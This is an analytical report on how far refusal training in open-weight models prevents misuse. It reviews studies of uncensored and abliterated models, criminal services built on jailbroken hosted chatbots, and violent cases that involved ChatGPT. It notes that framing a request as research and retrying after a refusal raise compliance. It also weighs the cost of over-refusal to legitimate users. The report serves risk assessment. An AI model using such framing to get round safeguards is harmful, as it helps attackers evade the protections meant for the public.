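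Hosted services therefore weaken refusal's protection most for the largest models, which many people could previously use only in the released version because they lacked the hardware to run a modified copy. Counts of downloadable models also miss versions that are available only through these services. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) notes that Abliteration.ai does not publish its modified weights, so its version of GLM-5.3 does not appear in any count of Hugging Face repositories. If the company closed, that version might disappear, but the altered copies that other people have uploaded would remain.

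## Has real misuse been traced to models without refusal?

Researchers have traced several dozen online services to models that rarely refuse, including one whose users wrote prompts describing child sexual abuse. Linking a particular crime to such a model is much harder. In six violent attacks and alleged plots, investigators or reporters identified the chatbot as ChatGPT, a hosted model which users can't edit to stop it refusing.

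People who cite this evidence often conflate three claims: that refusal-removed models exist, that criminal services run on them, and that someone used one to cause a particular harm. The thousands of uploads on Hugging Face prove only that the models exist. To show that a service runs on one, a researcher has to identify the service's underlying model, which the seller may be hiding. To tie a model to a harm, an investigator needs an offender and a record of which model they used. Even then, the offender might have caused the same harm without it.

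### What criminal services ran on in 2023

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground markets and forums for listings posted between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 14 services selling AI help with crimes such as writing malware and phishing emails. They obtained samples of nine and identified the model behind seven, mostly from source code, web traffic or hosting pages. They also trained a program to recognise which model had written a reply, and used it in three uncertain cases.

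Six of the seven services ran on OpenAI's hosted models. The seventh, FreedomGPT, ran on a version of the open-weight model Llama 2 that had refusal removed.

The paper classes the models behind four of the seven services as "uncensored", which can give a different impression. Three of those services used OpenAI's older Davinci models, which the researchers considered unfiltered but which people could only reach through OpenAI. All three stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024. FreedomGPT was still running in March.

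Lin and colleagues also found 198 free chatbots for malicious use on two public platforms, Poe and FlowGPT. All but two ran on closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, usually with a jailbreak, partly because the platforms supply those models to anyone building a chatbot there. But the Davinci models also wrote better malicious code and phishing material than the two uncensored open models in the study, so criminals in 2023 had little reason to prefer an open model. They may have more reason now that the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

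The study did not connect any of the services to a real attack. The researchers compared the services' output with previously reported malware, 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing web pages, and found no match. The test was weak because a language model rarely writes the same thing twice and a criminal would have used different prompts.

Sales figures are also poor evidence of harm. One service, WormGPT, took in about $28,000 in under two months. But the researchers paid for access and never received it, and other buyers complained of the same. Some of that money may therefore have come from people who got no model.

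### From 11,000 models to 52 websites

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a 2025 study partly by the same researchers, covers 17,104 models from Hugging Face, most of them found by searching for words such as "uncensored". The team labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, then trained a machine-learning system on these examples. It flagged 11,598 models as uncensored.

The system agreed with the researchers' labels 98.9% of the time. Those labels came from the models' descriptions, so the score mainly reflects how well the system predicts what an uploader would claim. To test behaviour, the researchers gave 55 harmful requests to 84 flagged models and 22 others. The flagged models answered 69% of the requests and the others 23%, but the researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which can misclassify replies. They picked the models to cover each way of making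 an uncensored model, so the test doesn't give an error rate for the whole list.

The list also includes models that nobody altered. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has almost 20 million downloads, and the researchers describe it as having no moderation mechanisms. Of the 11,598 models, about three-quarters are compressed copies and only 548 are abliterated. The total is better read as a count of downloadable models likely to answer harmful requests than of models stripped of refusal.

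The researchers then looked for services that use these models. They found 188 web applications that seemed to offer uncensored text, identified at least some of the models behind 65 of them, and matched 52 to models on their list. By far the most common service was role-play with sexual or disturbing themes, which 37 of the 52 offered. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

The paper classes 43 of these applications as malicious, but that count includes all role-play and storytelling of this kind, and sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries. One of the hacking services, WhiteRabbitNeo, markets itself as an assistant for security professionals. The researchers classed only 14 of 229 open-source applications on GitHub (6%) as malicious, compared with 25% in 10a Labs' automated classification of a larger set. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling, including one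 that imitates Hitler.

The researchers searched 16,106 listings on underground forums for the names of models they had flagged and found 32 that mentioned one. Twenty of these promoted an application, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build one at home. The search would have missed any service running on a jailbroken hosted model, so it can't show whether criminals have moved towards open models since 2023, when one service in seven used an open model.

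The study's clearest link to serious abuse is Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. The researchers learned from users' discussions on Discord that two of its models were renamed versions of Dolphin, a widely used family of models with refusals removed. Hacked data from Muah.AI included prompts describing child sexual abuse, content the service prohibits and has begun to remove. But subscribers on higher tiers could also choose closed models such as GPT-4, so it isn't certain which model answered those prompts.

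### Which models offenders have used

Accounts of violent crime more often name the chatbot. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the man behind an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives. CBS News' *College students' killings latest case to rely on ChatGPT as evidence* covers a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 and the killing of two University of South Florida students a year later. In both cases, authorities cite the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT.

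The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, includes the case of a 16-year-old in Israel charged with attempting an attack after consulting ChatGPT. In the database's *Incident 1625*, French investigators allege that a man used ChatGPT to research explosives for an attack in Paris, which he denies planning. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* discusses a shooting that the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT.

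These six people must have either asked things that ChatGPT doesn't refuse or worded their requests in a way that got an answer. The South Florida suspect allegedly asked whether a person can keep a gun at home without a licence, a question many law-abiding people might ask. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave the Florida State suspect information that was publicly available online. If these accounts are right, some offenders get what they want from a model without having to get around its refusals.

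In other cases the type of model is unknown. ASIS International reports that a 16-year-old who attacked a school in Finland in May 2025 had spent months preparing with a chatbot, but does not name the chatbot. *New Mexico man arrested for allegedly using AI to make child porn* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the suspect turned photographs of clothed children into sexual images with "AI apps". He did not use Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, but the apps could have been either hosted or downloaded.

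*A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes a major surge in child sexual abuse material to models that are partly or fully open source. Open models may well be responsible for much of this material, but a model can produce it because the developer never built in a safeguard, because the safeguard failed, or because someone removed it. Only removal bears on how much refusal training is worth. Image generators also need separate evidence, since the studies of refusal removal tested how language models reply to written requests.

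OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) describes groups linked to Islamic State and al-Qaeda getting operational help from chatbots by jailbreaking them. It is an AI-generated summary of other reports, so it is weak evidence about what any one group did.

A few online posts also refer directly to models with refusal removed. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get round a model's safeguards, and another user recommended Weidmann's removal tool. These posts suggest interest among people who might do harm, but the bombing claim is unverified and neither case is tied to a known attack or fraud.

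### Tech Against Terrorism's tracker

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress, reports that there are more than 30 public cases. Tech Against Terrorism itself links them to at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths.

These totals are good evidence that people planning violence use AI. But they don't separate cases involving refusal-removed models, open-weight models as released, and hosted models, so they can't be used to count how many depended on removing refusal. Using the 30 cases as evidence about open-weight models would require knowing which model each offender used. The totals also don't establish that AI caused the deaths, since an attacker who consulted a chatbot might have killed the same number of people without it.

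The tracker would be much more useful for this purpose if each entry had one more field, recording the model used and whether anyone had altered it. Many entries might have to read "unknown", but that would still be informative, because 25 hosted cases and five unknowns would support a different conclusion from the reverse.

### Rare, or hard to see?

One explanation for the shortage of confirmed cases is that offenders seldom need a model with its refusals removed. They already have hosted chatbots on their phones, and these often answer if the question is phrased well. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that the models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark gave usable information in reply to 32% of requests. The explanation also fits a theory, cited in Broekaret and Clarke's analysis for the Hudson Institute, that violent extremists typically choose tools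 that are cheap, simple and available off the shelf.

When OpenAI retired Davinci, the operators of the Davinci services could have switched to an open model, but the services were still down two months later. This also suggests that convenience favoured mainstream models. However, models with refusal removed have since become much cheaper and simpler to use, and some now run in a web browser, so convenience may no longer favour mainstream chatbots as strongly.

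The other explanation is that offenders do use these models and investigators don't find out. A hosting company can see what its customers ask and alert the police, but no company can do that for a model running on a laptop without an internet connection. OpenAI identified an account that it believed belonged to the Florida State suspect and shared it with the police. In the shooting that Digital Public Square discusses, OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the police, but the company did not. Meta contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, though that figure isn't limited to its AI products.

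Police and intelligence agencies are poorly placed to fill this gap. In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) discusses a cluster of violent extremist incidents from 2025 and 2026 and finds that the usual tools, such as social media monitoring and informants, failed to detect AI involvement in nearly every one.

A rough calculation shows how little the six ChatGPT cases can settle. Suppose offenders use local refusal-removed models exactly as often as hosted ones, but investigators are only a fifth as likely to discover the local use. Five hosted cases would then come to light for every local one, so each known case would have a 5 in 6 chance of being hosted:

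*chance that all six known cases are hosted = (5 ÷ 6)⁶ ≈ 0.33*

A run of six hosted cases would be unsurprising. If investigators discovered hosted and local cases equally often, the chance of all six being hosted would be (1 ÷ 2)⁶, or less than 2%, and the six cases would be fairly strong evidence that local use is less common. This calculation assumes the six are a random sample, which they aren't. Reporters may be more likely to mention a chatbot their readers have heard of.

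Investigators probably miss local use more often in some crimes than in others. After a shooting or bombing, the police usually know who did it and can search that person's devices. There they can find the downloaded model, a file of several gigabytes, and often saved conversations, unless the offender has deleted them. In a phishing campaign, the victim sees only the email, which doesn't reveal what model wrote it, and the sender may never be caught. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence that violent offenders rarely use models with refusal removed, but hardly any evidence about fraud and hacking.

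At least three of the six ChatGPT cases happened before the automated removal tool appeared in late 2025, and all those with known dates happened before Abliteration.ai began selling access to a large model in September 2026. Court cases can take years, so crimes committed with these newer options may not yet be in the public record.

Better evidence could help distinguish between the two explanations. Police could record whether the devices they seize contain a local model, and which one, in every case of a given type instead of only when AI seems relevant. If they still found few models with refusal removed, offenders probably aren't using them much. For users who later committed a crime, hosting companies could check what happened after they refused the user's request or closed the account. If the user then moved to a local model, that would show that hosted safeguards had pushed them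 there. If the user reworded the request instead, that would support the convenience explanation.

For cybercrime, researchers could repeat the *Malla* purchases with current services, choosing them because they sell criminal help, not because they advertise themselves as uncensored. In 2023, one in seven identified services ran on a model whose refusals had been removed. A much higher share today would be direct evidence that criminals had changed tools, even if nobody could trace individual frauds.

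## If most users never modify a model, how much harm does refusal prevent?

Refusal may prevent much of the harm that casual users would do, but very little of what determined users would do. Most users of open-weight models probably keep the released version, although nobody has published a sound estimate of how many. Even an exact figure wouldn't show how much harm refusal prevents, because a small minority of users could be responsible for most of the harm.

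### The argument from defaults

Most people don't modify the software they install. Someone who installs a model to draft emails has no reason to look for an abliterated copy. If that person later asks for something dangerous, in anger or out of curiosity, they will still be using the model that refuses. On this argument, refusal can be useful even if it can't withstand an attack, because it only has to be in place when an unprepared person asks.

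The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information. He says AI models let people find it faster and more easily, so those who lacked time, resources or ability can now get much further. Hadley means this as a warning about AI. But if such people depend on the model, a refusal hinders them more than it hinders a determined person with other sources.

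The argument is strongest for people in a crisis. Someone who wants to hurt themselves or somebody else may ask a chatbot how to do it. If the impulse passes before they find another source, the refusal has prevented harm, even if they could easily have bypassed it.

Refusal may also prevent harm by withholding encouragement, not just information. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that he worries more about models egging people on. He described abliterated models that cheerfully call building a bomb a great idea, and asked what that would do to someone with no other social connection. This is his impression from watching the models, not a measurement. But a model that refuses to help with a bomb also doesn't praise the plan, which is a benefit that tests of dangerous knowledge don't measure.

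Defaults could also matter a great deal for minors. Hadley says that teenagers and children make up a large proportion of the people becoming radicalised in Europe and the United States. Some will be skilled with computers, but many will use whatever chatbot is already on their phone.

People who use a model through an application have even less control over it. A pupil using a homework tutor built on an open-weight model cannot edit the model's weights or swap in another copy, so to the pupil it is much like a hosted model. The protection then depends on the business that built the tutor, which may have accidentally weakened the model's refusals when fine-tuning it.

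There is some evidence of what casual users do when a model doesn't refuse their requests. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* examined image tools that people can try on Hugging Face's website and found almost no safeguards. Visitors apparently often used the tools to make sexual images of people without their consent. This doesn't measure how much misuse refusals prevent in language models, and some visitors may have chosen the tools because they lacked safeguards. Still, many people evidently misuse tools that are easy to reach and don't refuse requests.

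### Do most people keep the released version?

Most people don't use open-weight models at all, so the claim that most people never modify a model can mislead. Orr writes that the vast majority use proprietary models through their official apps. The refusals that protect those people are ChatGPT's or Claude's, and would exist even if no developer published weights. The benefit of refusals in an open-weight model comes only from those its own users encounter, including the customers of businesses that build on it.

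Downloads are the most obvious way to compare released and modified models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads in September 2025 across all the modified models he collected. A single released model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open models. By September 2025, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 325.4 million times and Meta's Llama models 323.7 million times. Setting Sokhansanj's total against these two families gives a rough ratio:

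*43.1 ÷ (325.4 + 323.7) ≈ 0.066*

That is about 7 downloads of modified models for every 100 downloads of released Qwen and Llama models. Including other developers' models would lower the ratio.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, based on Hugging Face's own records. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million is about 2% of that total, but the total includes image generators, speech models and text classifiers, most of which have no refusals to remove.

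Neither 7% nor 2% is a sound estimate, because the sources counted downloads differently. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their older data. Sokhansanj used Hugging Face's unadjusted public totals and had no figures for 837 of his 8,608 repositories.

The result also depends on which models count as altered. Sokhansanj's total includes role-play models that may still refuse harmful requests. It excludes Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unaltered model that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts as uncensored. Adding that model's 19 million downloads would raise the total by 44%.

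A researcher could produce a much better estimate from existing data. Longpre and colleagues have published their weekly download records, so anyone with a carefully checked list of altered models could look up each one. This would give a reliable figure for those models' share of downloads, but not for their share of use.

### What downloads miss

A person or program that downloads a model may never use it. Lambert and Brand warn that bots and automated software tests inflate download counts, particularly for small models. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a popular program for running models, whose automatic tests keep downloading an old model that hardly anyone uses.

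Download counts can also understate the number of users. If a company downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers, Hugging Face counts one download.

The most awkward problem for the argument from defaults is that Hugging Face's download figures count anyone who removes refusal at home as a user of the original model, because that person starts by downloading the released version. The figures also omit downloads from other sites, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that a third of the uncensored models it identified had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms.

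| What happens | What Hugging Face counts | Effect on the apparent share of altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests fetch a popular released model | Many downloads | Too low |
| A company serves a released model to its customers | One download | Too high |
| A person removes refusal from their own copy | One download of the released version | Too low |
| A person gets an altered copy from another site | Nothing | Too low |
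| A researcher's search includes role-play models that still refuse | Downloads of those models | Too high |

These errors push in both directions and nobody has measured their size, so they don't cancel out in any predictable way.

Data from companies that run models come closer to measuring use. Lambert and Brand report open-model use on the OpenRouter marketplace, measured by the amount of text processed. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed 31.1% of that text and Xiaomi's 27.2%. Hosting companies usually supply the released version of a model, so most hosted use probably involves models with their refusals intact.

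However, these figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so a less popular altered model would not appear. Longpre and colleagues looked into OpenRouter but decided against relying on it because its selection of models and its set of users are limited. Other hosting companies have very different catalogues. Featherless' *Best uncensored AI models 2026* says the company's "uncensored" filter lists 781 models, though a catalogue doesn't show how many customers choose them.

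For *Silent Brothers*, a study of models that people run themselves, the security company SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a firm that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 machines running Ollama that outsiders could reach. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. At least 201 of the machines, or about one in 870, used standard instructions telling the model to drop its safeguards.

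That is weak evidence that people rarely want an uncensored model. The 201 machines are a minimum, since the researchers could see only some of the instructions. They also counted instructions, not altered weights, and an abliterated Llama still belongs to the Llama family. Ollama blocks outside access by default, so the scan missed everyone who kept that setting, including people careful to hide what they were doing.

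It is becoming less clear what counts as the released version of a model. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of organisations and hobbyists who compress, adapt and repackage models before other people use them. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. Compressing a model is not meant to change its refusals, but many people now get their default version from a repackager whose changes the developer doesn't control.

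The available data make it likely that most use of open-weight models involves versions that nobody has deliberately stripped of refusal, but they don't support a figure such as 90% or 99%.

### How often does an intact refusal work?

An unmodified model protects people only if it refuses harmful requests. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) announced the results of a pilot that put almost 2,500 single questions, drawn from real terrorist use cases, to 27 leading models.

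The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began by refusing but then supplied the content. Classifying responses by their opening words would therefore give a refusal rate of 72%. Around a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

Two of the 27 models were abliterated versions, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Including them makes the others look worse. If every model answered the same number of questions, and the first abliterated model fully refused the remaining 11%, the average refusal rate of the other 25 was slightly higher:

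*(27 × 57 − 11 − 0) ÷ 25 ≈ 61%*

Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers presented a request as research without changing its technical content. The two abliterated models raise both figures. If they complied equally often with either framing, compliance among the other 25 models rose from about 11% to about 38%.

The models with intact refusal training therefore refused most requests on the first attempt, even when the asker gave an innocent reason. The abliterated models complied about 95% of the time on average, so refusal made a real difference to what these models would output.

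But each question was a single attempt. A person who gets a refusal can try again with different words. If every attempt had a 42% chance of success and the attempts were independent, three tries would usually be enough:

*1 − (1 − 0.42)³ ≈ 0.80*

The true figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses a question once is likely to refuse a similar one. But a person can learn from each refusal what to leave out next time. Tech Against Terrorism did not test repeated attempts, and it calls its results a conservative floor. It also tested only in English and covered 26 of the 151 types of misuse on its list.

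The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. This weakens the argument from defaults, because the models refused least often on the subjects an unprepared attacker would be most likely to ask about. A person acting on impulse is more likely to have a knife than the materials for a bomb. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* cites Finnish court records showing that a 16-year-old researched a stabbing with ChatGPT.

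SOFX also describes tests of ten hosted chatbots' responses to teenagers planning violence. Claude, which did best, refused to assist in 68% of responses. Snapchat's chatbot refused in 54%, and some of its other replies contained information a violent user could act on. No company monitors conversations with an open-weight model on a teenager's laptop, so there is no further safeguard if the model fails to refuse.

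Some developers also release models that refuse much less than others. Tech Against Terrorism ranked Claude and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, as the safest. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked in the bottom four, alongside the two abliterated ones. Someone who wants a compliant model may therefore not need an altered copy, which limits how much harm one developer can prevent by training its own model to refuse more.

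A model that fails to comply has not necessarily prevented any harm. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, points out in DW's article that would-be attackers can find information about bombs and printed guns elsewhere online. If a person is refused and then finds the answer through a web search, the refusal has only delayed them by a few minutes. The pilot measured how models respond, so the rate of non-compliance it found is an upper limit on how often refusal stops people who ask once.

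### Most users, but how much of the harm?

One way to estimate how much harm refusal prevents is to divide the potential harm among groups of people. The harm prevented in each group is its share of the total, multiplied by the chance that its members keep the released version and the chance that refusal stops those who do. The sum across groups is the proportion of potential harm that refusal prevents.

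The following numbers are invented for illustration. Among casual users, 95% keep the released version, and refusal stops half of those who do. Among determined users, 10% keep it, and refusal stops a tenth of those who do.

| Casual users' share of the harm | Prevented among casual users | Prevented among determined users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.428 | 0.10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | About 43% |
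| 5% | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.024 | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.010 | About 3% |

The people, the model and the refusals are the same in both rows. Only the division of harm differs, and that difference makes refusal about thirteen times as valuable in one row as in the other.

The second row doesn't require many determined users. Imagine 1,000 people who would misuse a model, of whom 990 are casual and would each do one unit of harm. If each of the ten determined people would do 1,881 units, the casual users account for only 5% of the total:

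*990 ÷ (990 + 10 × 1,881) = 0.05*

A ratio of 1,881 to 1 is plausible if one person would send an abusive message and another would commit a mass killing. So refusal could prevent only about 3% of the harm even if 99% of misusers used the default model most of the time.

The calculation also gives some idea of what better refusal training would achieve. The pilot's models failed to comply with 83% of openly harmful requests. Suppose refusal stopped the same share of the casual users who kept the released version. If casual users accounted for 90% of the harm, the proportion of harm prevented would rise from 43% to 71%. If they accounted for 5%, it would rise only from about 3% to 5%.

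Different harms belong in different rows. Most people who hurt themselves in a crisis have probably not tried to find an altered model, so self-harm is closer to the first row. Building a biological weapon takes long preparation, so it is closer to the second. Fraud is harder to place, because many people might try it once while a few professionals do it every day. Nobody has measured these shares. Any single figure for how much harm refusal prevents therefore averages over very different problems.

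The calculation treats casual and determined people as fixed groups, so it may underestimate how much harm refusal prevents. Emily Klein, who studies extremism at the organisation Moonshot, told DW that AI can speed up a person's path to violence by validating their grievances before they start planning. A refusal or discouraging answer that interrupts this process could keep someone from becoming determined, preventing some of the harm that the calculation assigns to determined users. Klein also says there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists, so the size of this effect is unknown.

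### Do small obstacles deter people with bad intentions?

The calculation assumes that refusal stops only 1% of the harm that determined people would do. Defenders of refusal can reply that not everyone who wants to do harm is determined. Some are impatient, nervous or bad with computers, and a small obstacle may put them off.

Moonshot's researchers have seen behaviour that fits this reply. DW reports that they found supporters of extremist groups on Telegram, a messaging app, sharing prompts and links to conversations, working out together how to get the answers they wanted from chatbots, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. The supporters were paying for a service that refuses some requests and can report its users, even though free models that refuse almost nothing, and that no company monitors, were already available.

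They may have found ChatGPT more capable, or already had it on their phones. Either way, they stayed with it even though an alternative would have suited their purposes better. But they were also helping one another get past its refusals. A new prompt takes seconds to try, so people may stay with the default product out of convenience and still get an answer.

That pattern would put them between the two groups in the calculation. With invented probabilities of 0.9 that they keep the default and 0.2 that refusal stops them, refusal would prevent 18% of the harm they would otherwise do, compared with 1% for determined users.

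Whether this carries over to open-weight models is less clear. To switch to an altered model, a ChatGPT user has to learn to run one at home or find a company that sells access. Someone who already runs the released version has the software and hardware, and only needs to find and download the altered copy, which comes from the same site in the same format. The main obstacle is running any model at home, which has nothing to do with refusal training.

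Ready-made uncensored copies have made that last step very easy. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed an uncensored copy of Google's Gemma 4 that had apparently been downloaded 437,000 times. Even making such a copy takes only internet access and a laptop costing about $400, Noam Schwartz, chief executive of Alice, told NPR.

Popularity of this kind could undermine the argument from defaults by reaching casual users. Suppose altered copies became so familiar that casual users' chance of keeping the released version fell from 0.95 to 0.6. With 90% of the harm coming from casual users, the proportion that refusal prevents would fall from 43% to 27%:

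*0.90 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.001 ≈ 0.27*

The refusals themselves would be as good as before. People would just meet them less often.

Sokhansanj found that the five most popular accounts served 60.6% of all downloads of modified models. Compressed copies made up nearly half of the repositories but only about a tenth of the downloads. Most modified models get little attention. How much refusal training hinders a casual user may depend mainly on whether a few well-known modified copies appear near the top of search results or come built into an application.

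### The cost of refusing legitimate users

Refusals also affect people who mean no harm. NPR mentions users' complaints about models declining harmless requests. Schwartz says that models without safeguards can help catch bad actors and support cybersecurity research, and Hunter adds that police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the widely used removal tool, objects on principle. He compares AI models to search engines and argues that very few companies now decide what is acceptable to ask, which he says creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

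Hadley replies to the search-engine comparison that a chatbot holds a conversation, so it can coach someone through making a bomb instead of just finding them a manual. This is a good reason to treat some requests differently from a web search, but it does little to justify the larger number of refusals given to students, novelists or nurses who want a factual answer.

The pilot's research requests show how hard the two are to separate. A developer could train a model to be as suspicious of people who say they are researchers as it is of people who say they want to cause harm. That would cut compliance from 42% to 17%. Suppose 1,000 people give research as their reason, and 990 of them are telling the truth. The stricter model would turn away about 248 more genuine researchers and two or three more impostors:

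*990 × 0.25 ≈ 248*

*10 × 0.25 = 2.5*

The number of genuine researchers is made up. Refusing them in order to stop impostors might still be worthwhile for a subject such as nerve agents, but it would not be for most subjects, particularly if the impostors could then download an altered copy of the model.

Excessive refusal may also increase the supply of those copies. Weidmann objects to refusals because they restrict ordinary users, and thousands of people have since used or downloaded the results of his work. If a model's refusals annoy enough legitimate users, some will remove them and share the result, which people with worse intentions can also download. A developer who adds refusals to stop a few more casual misusers might therefore cause a modified version to appear sooner.

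Skilled users can get around refusals as easily as attackers can. A security professional whose model won't analyse malware can switch to an abliterated version. A nurse using a hospital's chatbot can't switch, and a pupil using a homework tutor probably wouldn't know that such versions exist. Stricter refusals in an open-weight model therefore mainly affect people who keep the default version, whether their reasons for asking are harmful or ordinary.

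## What credit should refusal get when a developer decides whether to release weights?

Refusal should get little or no credit against severe misuse, such as building a biological weapon, and some credit against everyday misuse by people who don't modify the released model. A developer who accepts this will test a model for severe risks with its refusals removed. OpenAI did that for gpt-oss, but few other developers have published such a test. Some researchers would instead start by asking how much danger a release adds to a world that already has many capable models.

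### No credit for severe misuse

OpenAI says a developer should test an open model for "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. Removing refusal from a mid-sized model costs a few dollars, and someone planning a mass killing will spend far more than that on other preparations. A test that leaves refusal in place therefore measures a model that such a person won't use.

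Casper and colleagues likewise say that judging real-world risk requires testing deliberately altered models. Their survey of safeguards for open-weight models covers only those that a user can't trivially disable, so it leaves out ordinary safety fine-tuning, including refusal training. They add that the omitted measures may still be crucial.

A decision that ignores refusal also holds up longer. If a developer has concluded that a model is acceptable without its refusals, the discovery of an easier way to remove them doesn't change that conclusion. A decision that relied on refusal could prove wrong within a week of release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights.

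One objection to giving refusal no credit in the release decision is that a developer short of money may then put less work into it, which would hurt the people it does protect, such as someone in a crisis. The answer is to require decent refusals as part of ordinary product safety, without counting them as protection against weapons.

Cost is another problem, because OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning used its own reinforcement-learning system, which a small developer can't afford to match. A small developer can still afford to abliterate its own model and rerun the tests it already has. This would miss whatever an attacker could gain from further training, but it would show what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

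### Credit that varies with the harm

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss reports how the released version handles disallowed content and jailbreaks, and separately reports biology and hacking tests on versions fine-tuned to be harmful. In effect, refusal counts towards the product's everyday safety but not towards the verdict on catastrophic risk.

The earlier illustrative calculation supports the same conclusion, since refusal prevented between 3% and 43% of the harm, depending on who did it.

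The difficulty is choosing the amount of credit. Suppose a developer won't release a model whose risk score is above 10, and a model scores 12 with its refusals removed. Giving refusal credit for preventing 10% or 20% of the harm leads to opposite decisions:

*12 × (1 − 0.10) = 10.8, so the developer withholds the model*

*12 × (1 − 0.20) = 9.6, so the developer releases it*

Nobody has measured the effect of refusal well enough to tell whether it reduces misuse by 10% or 20%, and the developer choosing the figure usually wants to release the weights. For severe harms, where a mistake could be catastrophic and permanent, it is safer to give refusal no credit. A rough estimate is enough for abusive messages or petty fraud.

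How much credit refusal deserves also depends on the model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's Beam model with 12 other open models on 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. Those ten would therefore answer most such requests even before anyone altered them, and a developer who credited one of them with the usual benefit of refusal would overstate its protection.

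Any credit should also shrink over time. Copies of popular models altered to remove refusal appear within days of release, and some become well known enough for casual users to find. As these copies spread, an estimate that assumes everyone starts with the released version becomes less accurate.

### Judging what the release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that the right measure is marginal risk. They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to first specify the threat, how much of it already exists and what defences are in place. That person should then present evidence that open models make the threat worse, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions.

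In phishing, for example, a fraudulent email has to get through a spam filter, and its link has to get past the browser's warnings, whether a person or a model wrote the text. If those defences stop most attacks, a model's refusal to write the email prevents little harm, so removing the refusal adds little. The approach also guards against blaming open models for harm that people could do as easily with a search engine.

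Marginal risk can be assessed without trusting refusals. OpenAI did this when it compared the harmful version of gpt-oss with existing open models. Several people who wrote the 2024 paper, including Bommasani, also worked on Casper and colleagues' paper, which calls for tests of altered models.

Reflection AI relied on marginal risk throughout its assessment of Beam. It rated the model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, meaning it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, but its 61% was only one point above four others. This small gap supports the claim that Beam adds little to what people can already download.

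The company also ran a small trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6. But 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The trial can't establish that, because no group worked without a model and Beam's refusals may have lowered its users' scores.

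Marginal risk has a further weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledged in their study of gpt-oss. Suppose each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last, and reviewers object only to increases above 15%. They would approve every release, yet after eight releases the danger would have more than doubled:

*1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14*

A fixed baseline, such as the models available on a particular date, would prevent this drift. So would a capability limit that applies regardless of which other models are available.

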